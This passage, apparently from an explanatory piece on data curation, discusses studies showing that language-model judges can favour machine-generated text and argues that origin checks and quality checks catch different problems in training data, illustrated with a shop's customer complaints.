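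A language model that judges quality may not be neutral about a text's origin either. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), language models favoured generated summaries, including those from smaller models, over human ones. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found a similar bias when language models reviewed scientific papers. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), by contrast, found no strong bias when a model judged whether rewritten documents were relevant to a search. The bias may depend on whether the judge scores writing or content, but a quality check could easily favour text that an origin check would remove.

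Checking items one at a time also can't reveal what is missing from the whole collection. A thousand AI-drafted complaints can each be clear and accurate even though the customers' own wording has been lost.

The criterion that matters depends on what the developer wants to learn from the data. For code, what matters most is whether the program works, and tests can check that regardless of who or what wrote it. For ratings or examples of how customers write, the source matters because a bot's preferences, however well expressed, are not evidence of what people prefer.

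Many items need both an origin check and a quality check. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared a check for unsupported claims with a score for general quality in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, and found that the two rejected largely different samples. Stronger judges caught unsupported claims more accurately when they had the exact source behind each sample. The data was synthetic, but a shop has the same problem with complaints, because a quality check can pass a rival's invented story about a broken kettle and an origin check can reject Ana's true one.
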